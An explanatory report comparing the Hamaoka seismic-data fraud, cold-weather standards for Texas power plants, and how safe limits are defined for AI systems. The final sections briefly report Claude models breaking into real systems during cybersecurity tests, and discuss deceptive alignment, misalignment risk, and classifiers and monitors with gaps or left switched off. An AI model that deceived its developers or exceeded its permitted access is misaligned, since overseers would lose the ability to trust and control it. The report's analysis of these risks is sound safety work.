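Raising a design basis depends on an honest calculation, usually done by the plant's owner. At Hamaoka, Chubu Electric spent years choosing the results it wanted. The plant stands above the zone where seismologists expect a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough, and its reactors have been shut since 2011, when the government asked the company to stop them. Chubu hoped to restart Units 4 and 3 and applied to the NRA for reviews of them in February 2014 and June 2015, respectively.

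The review depended on the standard ground motion, the strongest shaking the reactors must withstand. Engineers can estimate it from formulas based on past earthquakes or simulate the rupture of a particular fault. CNIC explains that the fraud concerned the simulations. The simulations combine many small earthquakes into a large one, using random numbers for details that nobody can know, such as where on each patch of the fault the waves start. The same assumed earthquake therefore produces a different record of shaking each time the program runs with new random numbers.

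At a review meeting in January 2019, Chubu Electric described a sensible way to deal with this scatter. It would run each case 20 times and use the wave closest to the average as the representative wave. Chubu's *基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), an interim report written after the fraud became public, describes two other methods that its staff had actually used.

Staff began using the first method by 2012 at the latest. They had a contractor produce many sets of 20 waves, for instance 100 sets, each with its own representative wave. They then picked the set they preferred and showed the NRA only that one. Every statement about the chosen set was true, since its representative wave was the closest to the average of its 20 waves.

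The second method began in 2018, after the NRA had asked for more severe assumptions. In May it told Chubu to include a fault close to the site and to let ruptures start nearer the surface, both of which tend to increase the calculated shaking. Chubu changed the depth from 8 kilometres to 5. Staff first checked the 100 representative waves and found none that suited them. They then loaded all 2,000 waves into a spreadsheet, removed those that exceeded a design curve the company had already drawn up from the formulas, and chose one of the rest. They then searched the pool for 19 others that would make the chosen wave look average.

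Staff skipped the first check for some combined earthquakes that they expected to cause especially strong shaking. They accepted waves up to, for example, 1.1 times the design curve, and consulted the engineers responsible for making the buildings and equipment earthquake-resistant before choosing one. The curve determined which simulations the NRA saw, even though the simulation was supposed to test whether the curve was high enough.

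The report's figure of 2,000 is only an example. According to NEI Magazine, the NRA found that Chubu had asked its contractor to select from more than 1,000 waves, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

In September 2023, after nine years of review, the NRA accepted 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, as a reasonable figure for the strongest shaking, Xinhua reports. In October 2024, Chubu Electric presented a table in Shizuoka, the plant's home prefecture, that listed the review of every ground-motion item as finished.

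### How the fraud came out

From 2018, Chubu staff in the department that did the work said repeatedly that the slides for the NRA should describe what the department was really doing, but the slides stayed the same. World Nuclear News reports that senior managers also dismissed warnings from whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021.

The NRA received a tip from an outsider in February 2025. Its staff began questioning Chubu in May, and after three meetings the company still said it could explain its method. On 30 October the staff asked to see the contractor's original reports. Less than four weeks later, the department told Chubu's compliance office that it had no reasonable explanation for what those reports contained. Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026, and the NRA stopped the review.

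Chubu responded to the questioning with further misconduct, retroactively collecting and rewriting data for 69 of the 225 cases under investigation, according to NEI Magazine. "We suspect there was a cover-up," NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka said.

In September 2026, a committee of outside lawyers reported misconduct such as false explanations and concealment in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). It had too little material to judge the other 17. The committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation. But top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over the delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The president and chairman both resigned, and Chubu announced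 that it would withdraw the two applications and apply again after reforming itself.

The data manipulation may have begun before the Fukushima accident. In August 2009 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake shook Hamaoka's Unit 5 several times harder than the neighbouring units and partly beyond its design limits. *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026), a Kyodo story reposted by nuclear-news, cites an unnamed source who said the manipulation may have begun with the effort to restart that reactor. If so, the temptation existed before the stricter standards of 2013, though those standards raised the stakes.

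Chubu submitted an improvement plan on 26 November 2026, as the industry ministry had ordered. It also announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). The NRA had not yet imposed its own penalty. According to Xinhua, Japanese media reported on 1 December, citing unnamed sources, that NRA staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty would probably follow by the end of the year.

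### How much can selection change?

If the strength of the shaking varies from run to run in a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 100 gal, the lowest of 1,000 random draws will on average be about 680 gal, or 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. Every draw is still an unaltered result from the correct program with the correct assumptions.

Chubu's methods had to leave the chosen wave looking average, so some waves in its set had to be weaker. The weakest wave Chubu could present was therefore the middle one of the 20 weakest in the pool.

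| How the representative wave is chosen | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Closest to the average of 20, as Chubu told the NRA | 1,000 gal |
| Lowest of 100 such representative waves | 940 gal |
| Middle of the 20 weakest in a pool of 1,000 | 760 gal |
| Lowest single wave in a pool of 1,000 | 680 gal |
| Middle of the 20 weakest in a pool of 30,000 | 650 gal |

In this example the first method gains only about 6%, because averages of 20 waves vary much less than single waves. That may be why staff found no suitable wave among the 100 representatives in 2018 and then searched the individual ones. Enlarging the pool from 1,000 waves to 30,000 lowers the result by only about another 110 gal.

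A real wave shakes the ground in three directions, with a different strength at every frequency. Chubu's staff were looking for waves that fitted under a curve, and these were not necessarily the weakest available. The true effect on the design is still in dispute. In March 2026 Chubu could not say what an honest selection would have given. Yamanaka told a parliamentary committee in November that a report had put the shaking 10% to 20% too low. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member, replied on 3 December that this figure described one case and was neither the average nor the maximum, according to his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata.

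### What kind of checking would have caught it?

By October 2019 the NRA had held 37 meetings on earthquakes, tsunamis and other natural hazards at Hamaoka and 60 on the plant's equipment, according to a briefing published by the city of Shimada. But a reviewer who recalculated the average of the 20 waves he was given would have found that it was correct and that the representative wave was the closest to it. He would not have known how many other waves there had been.

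Chubu's internal checks had the same gap. Its quality staff compared the slides with the supporting documents, and from June 2018 an in-house expert outside the earthquake team checked whether the slides included the necessary evidence. A few people in the department chose the waves without writing down their reasons, and instructed the contractor in meetings and emails. The contractor's reports generally left out the rejected waves.

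An independent calculation would have exposed the second method quickly. The NRA could have taken Chubu's assumptions about the fault, drawn its own random numbers and produced 20 waves. In the example above, the average of 20 unselected waves has a standard deviation of about 22 gal, so two such averages should typically differ by only about 32 gal. If Chubu's average were 760 gal and the NRA's 1,000, the gap would be 240 gal, more than seven times the typical difference.

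The first method is harder to catch this way. A gap of about 60 gal is less than twice the usual difference, so a reviewer who made only one comparison could attribute it to chance. But Chubu's documents show the first method in at least 105 cases, and chance is very unlikely to produce differences in the same direction every time. To detect the method, a reviewer would have had to compare several cases and look at the direction of the differences.

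The NRA would not have had to repeat all 225 calculations either. Chubu's staff told the internal investigation that they had used the second method in 80 of them, so a random sample of ten would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one of those.

Tatsumi told parliament that, according to the lawyers' report, the people at Chubu had feared a cross-check by the NRA most, and that some of the misconduct would not have happened if the NRA had done such checks. Yamanaka nevertheless ruled out cross-checks, Shimbun Akahata reports, and said that the NRA was considering whether to make companies keep important data traceable. The newspaper's party opposes nuclear power, but the claim about deterrence is plausible, because staff have to worry about every calculation if someone may repeat any of them.

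Traceability would help, since the contractor's reports eventually disproved Chubu's account. It works less well against people willing to rewrite records or run the extra simulations where no records are kept. A simpler safeguard would be for the NRA to issue the random numbers after Chubu had fixed its assumptions about the fault. Chubu would then have no choice of waves, because there would be only one set of 20, which anyone with the program could reproduce.

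## How is the cold standard for power plants set now, and has it been tested?

Texas power plants had no required minimum temperature when they froze in February 2021. They now have two, one from the state and one from NERC, the national standards body. ERCOT has not had to cut off customers in any winter storm since, but none of those storms was as severe as the one in 2021.

### The Texas law and rule

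Texas passed Senate Bill 3 within months of the 2021 freeze. The law required the Public Utility Commission to make owners of power plants and transmission facilities prepare for extreme weather, and gave the Railroad Commission the same task for gas. The utility commission's first rule, from October 2021, required owners to carry out the recommendations made after the 2011 freeze, fix the problems they had in the winter of 2020–21, and swear before a notary that they had done so.

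The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Repealing 16 TAC §25.55 and Adopting New 16 TAC §25.55* (2022) added a temperature requirement, which took effect in December 2023. Each plant must prepare to keep running at the "95th percentile minimum average 72-hour wind chill" for its part of the state. ERCOT calculates this from weather records going back to 1899. Bailey's *Cold Weather Risk* (2026), a presentation for NERC's regional body in Texas, lists the results, which range from −27.6 °C in the Panhandle to −7.7 °C around Houston, with −18.1 °C around Dallas.

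The percentile seems to refer to the coldest three days of each winter, because the coldest 5% of all three-day periods would include much milder weather than these figures. If so, about one winter in 20 would have a three-day spell colder than the standard, and the chance of at least one such winter in a decade would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

ERCOT must inspect every generating plant at least once every three years. By April 2026 it had done 4,588 inspections of plants and transmission sites, according to ERCOT's *Weatherization* (2026). When an owner fails an inspection, ERCOT sets a deadline for repairs and reports the owner to the commission if it misses that deadline. The Texas Utilities Code's *Weather Emergency Preparedness* section requires the commission to fine owners who do not fix a violation within a reasonable time. The 2021 law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation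 per day.

The commission judges owners on their preparation, so a plant that freezes may prompt an investigation, but the failure is not in itself a violation. Environmental and consumer groups wanted a stricter temperature standard for black start plants, many of which had failed in 2021, but the commission said this was outside the scope of the rule.

The Railroad Commission adopted a separate rule for gas facilities in August 2022, as Jewell (2023) notes in *Winter Weatherization Workshop*. The rule covers facilities that the state considers critical to the electricity supply, but it does not specify a temperature. Operators must take the measures that a prudent operator would, given the facility's age, its location and the local weather. ERCOT does not inspect gas wells or pipelines. A power plant can therefore meet its own standard and still shut down because a frozen well has cut off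 its gas.

### The coldest 0.2% of winter hours

The current national standard, NERC's *Extreme Cold Weather Preparedness and Operations* (EOP-012-3), has been in force since October 2025. It relies on an "Extreme Cold Weather Temperature" that each owner calculates for each generating unit. The standard does not define this term, but *Determining Extreme Cold Weather Temperature* (2025), guidance from the plant owners' association NAGF, gives NERC's definition. The owner takes every hourly temperature reading from December, January and February since the start of 2000 and finds the temperature that marks off the coldest 0.2%.

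An average winter, from December to February, has about 2,166 hours, and 0.2% of that is about 4.3 hours. A plant that exactly meets the standard can therefore face colder air than it is prepared for during about 4.3 hours of an average winter.

Those hours are not spread evenly across winters. They total about 113 over the 26 winters since 2000, and in February 2021 alone parts of Texas stayed below freezing for more than 100 hours in a row. If the 113 coldest hours on record at some site all came from that one storm, the required temperature would be the mildest of the 113. A plant that could run at that temperature but no colder could then fail for nearly all of those hours and still meet the standard.

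NERC's *Calculating Extreme Cold Weather Temperature* (2024) works through an example using about ten winters of readings from one weather station. The required temperature is about −17 °C, but the station recorded a low of −24 °C and 35 hours colder than the requirement.

The record also leaves out December 1989, when Texas needed more heating per person than in 2021. NERC starts the record in 2000 because the National Weather Service finished modernising its stations that year, which gave better data from more places. The start date probably matters less than the percentile. Counting near misses, Texas had about one such cold spell every 18 years between 1950 and 2021, compared with one in the 26 winters that NERC uses. A longer record would therefore make extreme cold look roughly one and a half times as common, but a percentile of all winter hours would still exclude most of it.

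Owners do the calculation themselves, using weather records that have gaps. NAGF shows how two missing readings can push the result above freezing, which would exempt the unit from the temperature requirement. Until October 2027, NERC will not penalise an owner for an honest mistake in the calculation. Owners therefore have some room to make choices that suit them, though far less than Chubu Electric had at Hamaoka, because most of the weather data are public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

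### What plants must do, and who is exempt

The state rule and the NERC standard both apply in Texas, and they differ in almost every detail.

| | Texas rule | NERC, existing plants | NERC, plants that open from October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather record | 1899–2021 | Since 2000 | Since 2000 |
| Temperature | Three-day average wind chill, 95th percentile | Coldest 0.2% of winter hours | Coldest 0.2% of winter hours |
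| Wind | Part of the wind chill | Left to the owner's judgement | 32 km/h |
| Duration | "Sustained operation" | None stated | 12 hours |

If an existing plant cannot run at its required temperature, its owner must have a plan to fix the problem. The owner then has two years to repair existing freeze protection and four years to add new protection. If a unit freezes at or above its required temperature, the owner must normally fix it before the next December and has up to three years to fix similar units elsewhere. The owner has no such duty if the unit fails in colder weather than that.

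Owners can prove how much cold a unit can withstand by citing its design temperature, an engineering analysis, or a record of the unit running for at least an hour at that temperature. Most of the freeze-related outages in 2021 happened above the temperatures that owners had stated for their plants, so a stated temperature is weak evidence of what a plant can withstand. The standard also requires annual inspections, which are more likely to find faults such as an unplugged heater.

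Plants that do not normally run below freezing are exempt, even if an operator may call on them in an emergency. Owners of other plants can declare a "constraint", a reason they cannot install a particular protection. Constraints include structural limits on wind turbine towers, clearing snow from solar panels, and measures that would void a warranty. An owner can also argue that the expense would force a plant to close early or stop a new one from being finished. NERC or its regional body must approve each declaration, and the owner must review it every three years.

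### FERC's objections

The exemptions were much looser in the first version of the standard. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023) accepted it as better than nothing and told NERC to rewrite much of it. Owners could exempt themselves by citing any "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint, which they defined themselves. Existing plants had five years to comply, and then had to run for only one hour at the required temperature. Owners had no deadline for finishing their corrective plans.

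Grid operators objected that the definition left out weather before 2000. FERC called it a "reasonable starting point" and acknowledged that temperatures could fall below the temperature it sets. Texas generating companies wanted to count a lack of guaranteed cost recovery as a constraint, but FERC refused because that would have excused nearly every company in a competitive market.

NERC replaced this version before it took effect. The second version dropped the one-hour figure for existing plants without setting a longer one. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024) required five more changes. The second version still let owners claim exemptions on grounds such as "reasonable cost" and "good business practices", and nobody had to check their declarations.

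The third version fixed most of this, and FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) approved it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that no auditor could objectively check a claim that winter protection would force a plant to close. The objection is a good one because the officer who signs such a claim works for the company that would save the cost of the protection. Its practical importance depends on how many owners make the claim. FERC kept the exemption for such claims but ordered NERC to report every two years, starting by October 2026, on how many constraints it approves and how much capacity they cover.

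NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) calls the risk from constraints limited and finds no sign that the standards are failing. But the temperature requirement for existing plants took effect only in October 2025, so there had been little opportunity to test it.

### The storms since 2021

Three later storms have tested the Texas grid. ERCOT compares them by wind chill, and Bailey adds up the outages and partial losses of output that plants reported.

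| Storm | Lowest wind chill | Reports of lost output | Sum of the losses | Most load shedding ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Below −18 °C | 2,599 | 257,311 MW | 20,000 MW |
| December 2022 | Below −18 °C | 702 | 59,867 MW | None |
| January 2024 | Below −18 °C | Fewer at coal, gas and other thermal plants than in 2022 | | None |
| January 2026 | Not below −18 °C | 1,312 | 87,292 MW | None |

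The sums count a unit again each time it failed, so the first sum is far larger than the whole Texas fleet. They are useful only for comparing storms.

These storms were easier even though demand was about as high as it would have been in February 2021 without load shedding. It peaked at about 74,500 MW in December 2022 and about 78,300 MW in January 2024, compared with ERCOT's estimate of 76,819 MW for February 2021.

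However, none of the later storms was as cold for as long across Texas as the 2021 freeze, which ERCOT describes as the most severe in decades. The 2022 and 2024 storms brought very low wind chills but for less time, and the 2026 storm lasted longer than any other since 2021 but was less cold. The December 2022 storm reached much further east, where grid operators had to cut off customers.

Elsewhere in the country, the grid came closer to failing during the 2026 storm. *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026), a review for a power industry magazine, reports that the system ran "very close to the edge".

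### Weatherization or batteries?

Texas has added large amounts of solar power and batteries since 2021, and *ERCOT*, a Texas Tribune article (Cobler, 2026), credits them with bolstering the grid. The absence of load shedding therefore does not prove that weatherization works. Outages at thermal plants are better evidence of whether it does, because solar power and batteries do not keep pipes at a gas plant from freezing.

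ERCOT reports that these outages were lower in January 2024 than in December 2022, and close to or below the 2022 level in January 2026. Bailey's figures include 87% more reports of lost output in 2026 than in 2022, but they are not directly comparable with ERCOT's because they cover all kinds of plant and count repeats. The average loss per report also fell, from 85 MW to 67 MW. Much of the increase in reports may have come from wind, solar and battery sites, or from units that failed several times in a longer storm.

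By far the largest fall in outages came between February 2021 and December 2022, when only the first state rule was in force. The required temperatures came later, and thermal outages have stayed roughly level since. Either the basic repairs and inspections or the milder weather caused most of that fall. ERCOT's comparison doesn't show which, because it does not adjust for temperature or duration. ERCOT also runs the inspections, so it has an interest in the answer, although it credits "many reforms" and not weatherization alone.

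Batteries would have been most useful in the first minutes of the 2021 emergency, when the grid's frequency was falling, because they can respond in well under a second. They would have helped much less over the next three days. Batteries that can supply 10,000 MW for two hours could have covered half of the largest power cut for that long, but would then have needed spare power to recharge. Solar panels can provide some at midday, but winter demand often peaks before sunrise.

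The Texas Administrative Code now contains a reliability standard for the grid. A simulation must show no more than one shortage in ten years on average, and none expected to last 12 hours or more. The load shedding in 2021 lasted about 70 hours. One input to the simulation is the percentage by which weatherization reduces weather-related outages, which planners still have to assume.

### The winter of 2026–27

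*New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that NERC expects demand to rise this coming winter in 21 of the 23 regions it covers, with data centres one of the main reasons. NERC considers the power supply better than last year, but *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that limits on pipelines and power lines could cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England in extreme weather.

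DiGangi (2026) found in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* that average weekly peaks in Texas over six weeks of the summer all exceeded a record from 2023. Cobler reports that demand could double by 2032. That forecast is uncertain, partly because the state has paused new connections for data centres while ERCOT audits them. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by that month.

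Data centres run day and night, so they add to demand in the cold hours before dawn, when solar panels produce nothing. Many have their own generators, and in an emergency grid operators can ask the US Department of Energy for authority to make them switch to them, which would leave more grid power for heating.

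## How are the limits of safe operation defined for AI systems?

The owner of a Texas power plant can state its limit as a temperature, but the limits of an AI system depend on where it operates, who uses it and what it can do. Makers of self-driving vehicles have the most practice at writing down such limits. They draw up an operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which a vehicle should drive safely, such as road types, weather and speed. A robotaxi's domain might include the streets of one city at up to 70 kilometres an hour, in rain but not in snow.

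Unlike a coastal reactor, an automated car can avoid conditions it cannot handle. It can pull over if snow starts to fall, for example, so its maker can begin with a narrow domain and widen it later. This works only if the car detects that it is leaving the domain. At the highest level of automation, a car has no restricted domain because it must cope with any road in any weather.

### Failing inside the declared domain

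Listing a condition in the declared domain does not mean that the model has learned to handle it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three regions, each inside the one before: the world, the declared domain, and the part of that domain that the model has learned from its training data. The learned part can also have gaps. The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for European roads.

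| Where the sign falls | Example | Why the detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the declared domain | A Chinese sign | Nobody designed the detector for it |
| In the domain, but outside what the model has learned | A rare European sign | Few training images include it |
| In a gap within the learned region | A European sign that the model failed to learn | Developers chose the settings with the best overall score |

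A car that misreads either of the European signs fails in conditions where its maker has claimed it is safe. Similarly, most of the Texas plants that froze in 2021 failed at temperatures above their stated minimums.

Developers can add a monitor that checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike the data they used to train or test the model. Such a monitor has a fair chance of flagging the rare sign. It may miss a sign that the model failed to learn from its training data, because the image resembles that data. Some monitors check the model's own uncertainty instead, but a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer.

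Operating conditions can also change after testing. A camera system trained on daytime pictures may be used at night, when signs look different but mean the same thing. The distribution of inputs, p(x), has then changed, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), has not. Hodge and colleagues give several causes, including worn sensor mountings and heavier rain than the designers anticipated. Developers may also lack data on the most dangerous situations because collecting it would put people at risk.

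Random testing is a poor way to find small gaps. If a gap affects one sign in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 random tests all miss it is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A fleet that reads a million signs a day would encounter the same gap about 100 times daily.

### A model with no fixed use

A car maker knows that its cars will be driven on roads, but the developer of a general language model may have one customer who uses it to write poetry and another who uses it to sort hospital patients by urgency. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the safety of a general model cannot be evaluated as a whole, because each use brings its own risks. Aviation regulators likewise certify specific aircraft designs against specific requirements, rather than flying vehicles in general.

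Khlaaf's solution is to give general AI systems operational design domains too, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The assessor describes the use under five headings:

- the application, such as law or health
- the people involved, from users to those whose data the model processes
- the interfaces and components through which harm could occur
- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability
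- assets, such as data and computing power

The assessor lists hazards within that description and rates each by its probability and severity. Khlaaf lists 17 application areas and eight main roles for people, which already makes 136 combinations.

This approach would suit a hospital buying a chatbot, since the hospital knows its patients, staff and procedures. But Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the probabilities, which is the hardest part for a system whose designers control how it learns but not what it learns. A list of intended uses also does little to stop a customer who wants to build a weapon.

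Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools or controlling machines, are harder still to confine. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an operational design domain for agents that covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time of day), the rules on authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. In its example, a care robot is asked to visit three rooms. The system blocks the visit to one room because it is closed for a medical procedure, and limits the robot's speed in a corridor that is dim but still within the domain. Further limits set how much the agent may do without supervision, which tools it may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint.

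In this design, one layer checks the plan against instructions and policy, another checks that the robot is inside its domain, and a third controls its movements. Unlike the layers in defence in depth, each covers a different requirement, so all three have to work. If each layer works 99% of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, the whole system is safe about 97% of the time (0.99³).

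Limits of safe operation are harder to define for an agent on the internet than for a care home, which has a floor plan, because the agent can reach systems that nobody has listed. The agent may also have wrong information about its surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which the company's Claude models were told they were in a simulation, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

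### Hazards and guards

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent decades on the safety of software in aircraft, nuclear plants and other critical systems, think AI developers should borrow more from those fields. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, summarise the traditional process in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what effect the system should have on it.
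3. Look for circumstances in which the two together could cause harm (hazard analysis).
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard (requirements validation).
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the whole argument that it is safe.

In the third step, nuclear engineers set the design basis by choosing worst-case events to represent all the lesser ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing the same for AI, but admit that it may be difficult to list enough events to cover the possibilities.

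They also insist that hazards depend on the environment in which a system is used. A program that invents facts is only a nuisance in a game but is dangerous in a chemical plant. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. The first five steps are difficult for the developer of a general model because the developer does not know the environment in which it will be used. The next two are difficult because the developer does not fully understand how the model works.

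According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure at the seventh step. The failures arose in requirements validation or the earlier steps it depends on. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance neglects hazard analysis and requirements validation. Even "Guaranteed Safe AI", a proposal for mathematical guarantees about AI behaviour, explicitly covers only three of the eight steps and omits both.

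One proposal for handling a component that nobody fully understands is to define a protection envelope, a region of operation in which the system stays safe, and enforce it with a separate, simple device called a guard. A reactor's protection system measures a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and can shut the reactor down without a detailed model of the core. Similarly, a company could let an AI agent pay invoices while a few lines of ordinary code block any payment above $10,000 or to an unfamiliar account. Engineers can verify that code thoroughly even if they cannot verify the model.

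A guard such as a limit on payments depends on harm showing up in something easy to measure. No comparable measurement exists for advice on making a pathogen, so developers detect dangerous requests with classifiers, which are themselves trained models. A classifier can have gaps in what it has learned, just as the model it guards can. It may still be useful, but it gives much less assurance than a limit on payments.

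Testing cannot easily provide the missing assurance. The most critical functions may need to fail less than once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A developer could finish in about four months by running a million copies of a model, but every copy would have the same weaknesses, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

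Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish resilience to events within the design basis from resilience to events beyond it, including those dismissed as incredible and those nobody has thought of. They want developers to plan for recovery as well as prevention, but recognise that some losses, such as a leaked secret, are permanent. The connections and spare resources that help against unexpected events can make a system more expensive and less suited to expected ones.

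### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, have mostly avoided the problem of unlimited uses by defining limits in terms of what a model can do. The method has five parts:

- **Threat model:** a specific route to a catastrophe, such as a person with little training using the model to make a biological weapon.
- **Capability threshold:** the level of ability at which that route becomes realistic.
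- **Evaluations:** tests of whether the model has reached the threshold.
- **Safeguards:** protections for models that have reached it, such as filters, monitoring and security against theft.
- **Safety case or risk report:** an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind has called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic originally organised its framework around AI Safety Levels, which tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, those levels appear only in an appendix. The main text covers industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with rules for outside review.

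Version 3 of the policy also changed what happens when a developer cannot show that a model is safe. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally in that case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A nuclear regulator can refuse a permit to a plant that fails to meet its design basis. Under its own policy, Anthropic chooses the hazards, sets the thresholds, tests its models and decides how to respond to the results. This leaves outside reviewers as the main check, and the policy does not give them a regulator's powers.

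A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic worries that AI will take over AI research and accelerate it beyond anyone's control. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company thinks this could become a problem once AI has doubled the pace of progress. Nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI, so measuring a doubling depends on an estimate.

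The evidence on this threshold has been weak. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring too high on its tests for the results to reveal much, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. In August, Anthropic again judged that its models had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence. METR reviewed extensive non-public data and agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

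A more ordinary failure is a safeguard that is not switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Similarly, power plant staff had left oil heaters unplugged before the 2011 freeze. In both cases, an assessor who read only the design would have counted the protection as working.

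### Safety cases and their critics

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute took up the idea in the 2020s, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that they adopted the term while omitting much of the method.

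Their main complaint is that frontier safety cases tend to begin too late, with a finished model. Developers test it, find no dangerous ability or behaviour, and conclude that they can release it. Aircraft engineers also test, but their argument for safety rests on decisions they made throughout design and manufacture. For an AI model, the equivalent might include removing dangerous biological information from the training data, or considering before training whether a new architecture would hide the model's reasoning from its developers. The case would then continue through monitoring after release until the developer retires the model.

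Feakins and colleagues also object that developers have no clear rule for choosing hazards. One influential proposal for AI safety cases considers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only if it could cause that much harm. A hazard analyst would want to record it even below that threshold, because the same fault might cause a small loss in one setting and a disaster in another.

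Extreme harms are also difficult to weigh. Engineers usually consider a harm's probability together with its severity, but if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a tiny probability makes the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This principle alone does not solve the problem, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss. Someone still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or decide which probabilities to ignore, as the NRC proposes to do for reactor events rarer than once in a million years.

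Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is built from evidence collected throughout development, while a bad one becomes "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made. They sketch a better argument covering weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Their sketch is easier to check for missing steps than most, but it cites existing tests and training methods, so the evidence is no stronger.

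### Anthropic's claim about misalignment risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assesses the company's models as of 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. In April, after assessing a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic still called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. SiliconANGLE reports that the company raised the rating to "low" because its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

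The August assessment concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily. The argument consists of eight claims, all of which Anthropic needs to be roughly right about:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has a low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects the models' behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
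4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations has a low expected harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known kind or the kind limited to certain situations.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind that affects behaviour everywhere.
7. The threat models cover enough of the ways in which harm could occur.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

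In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the low rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

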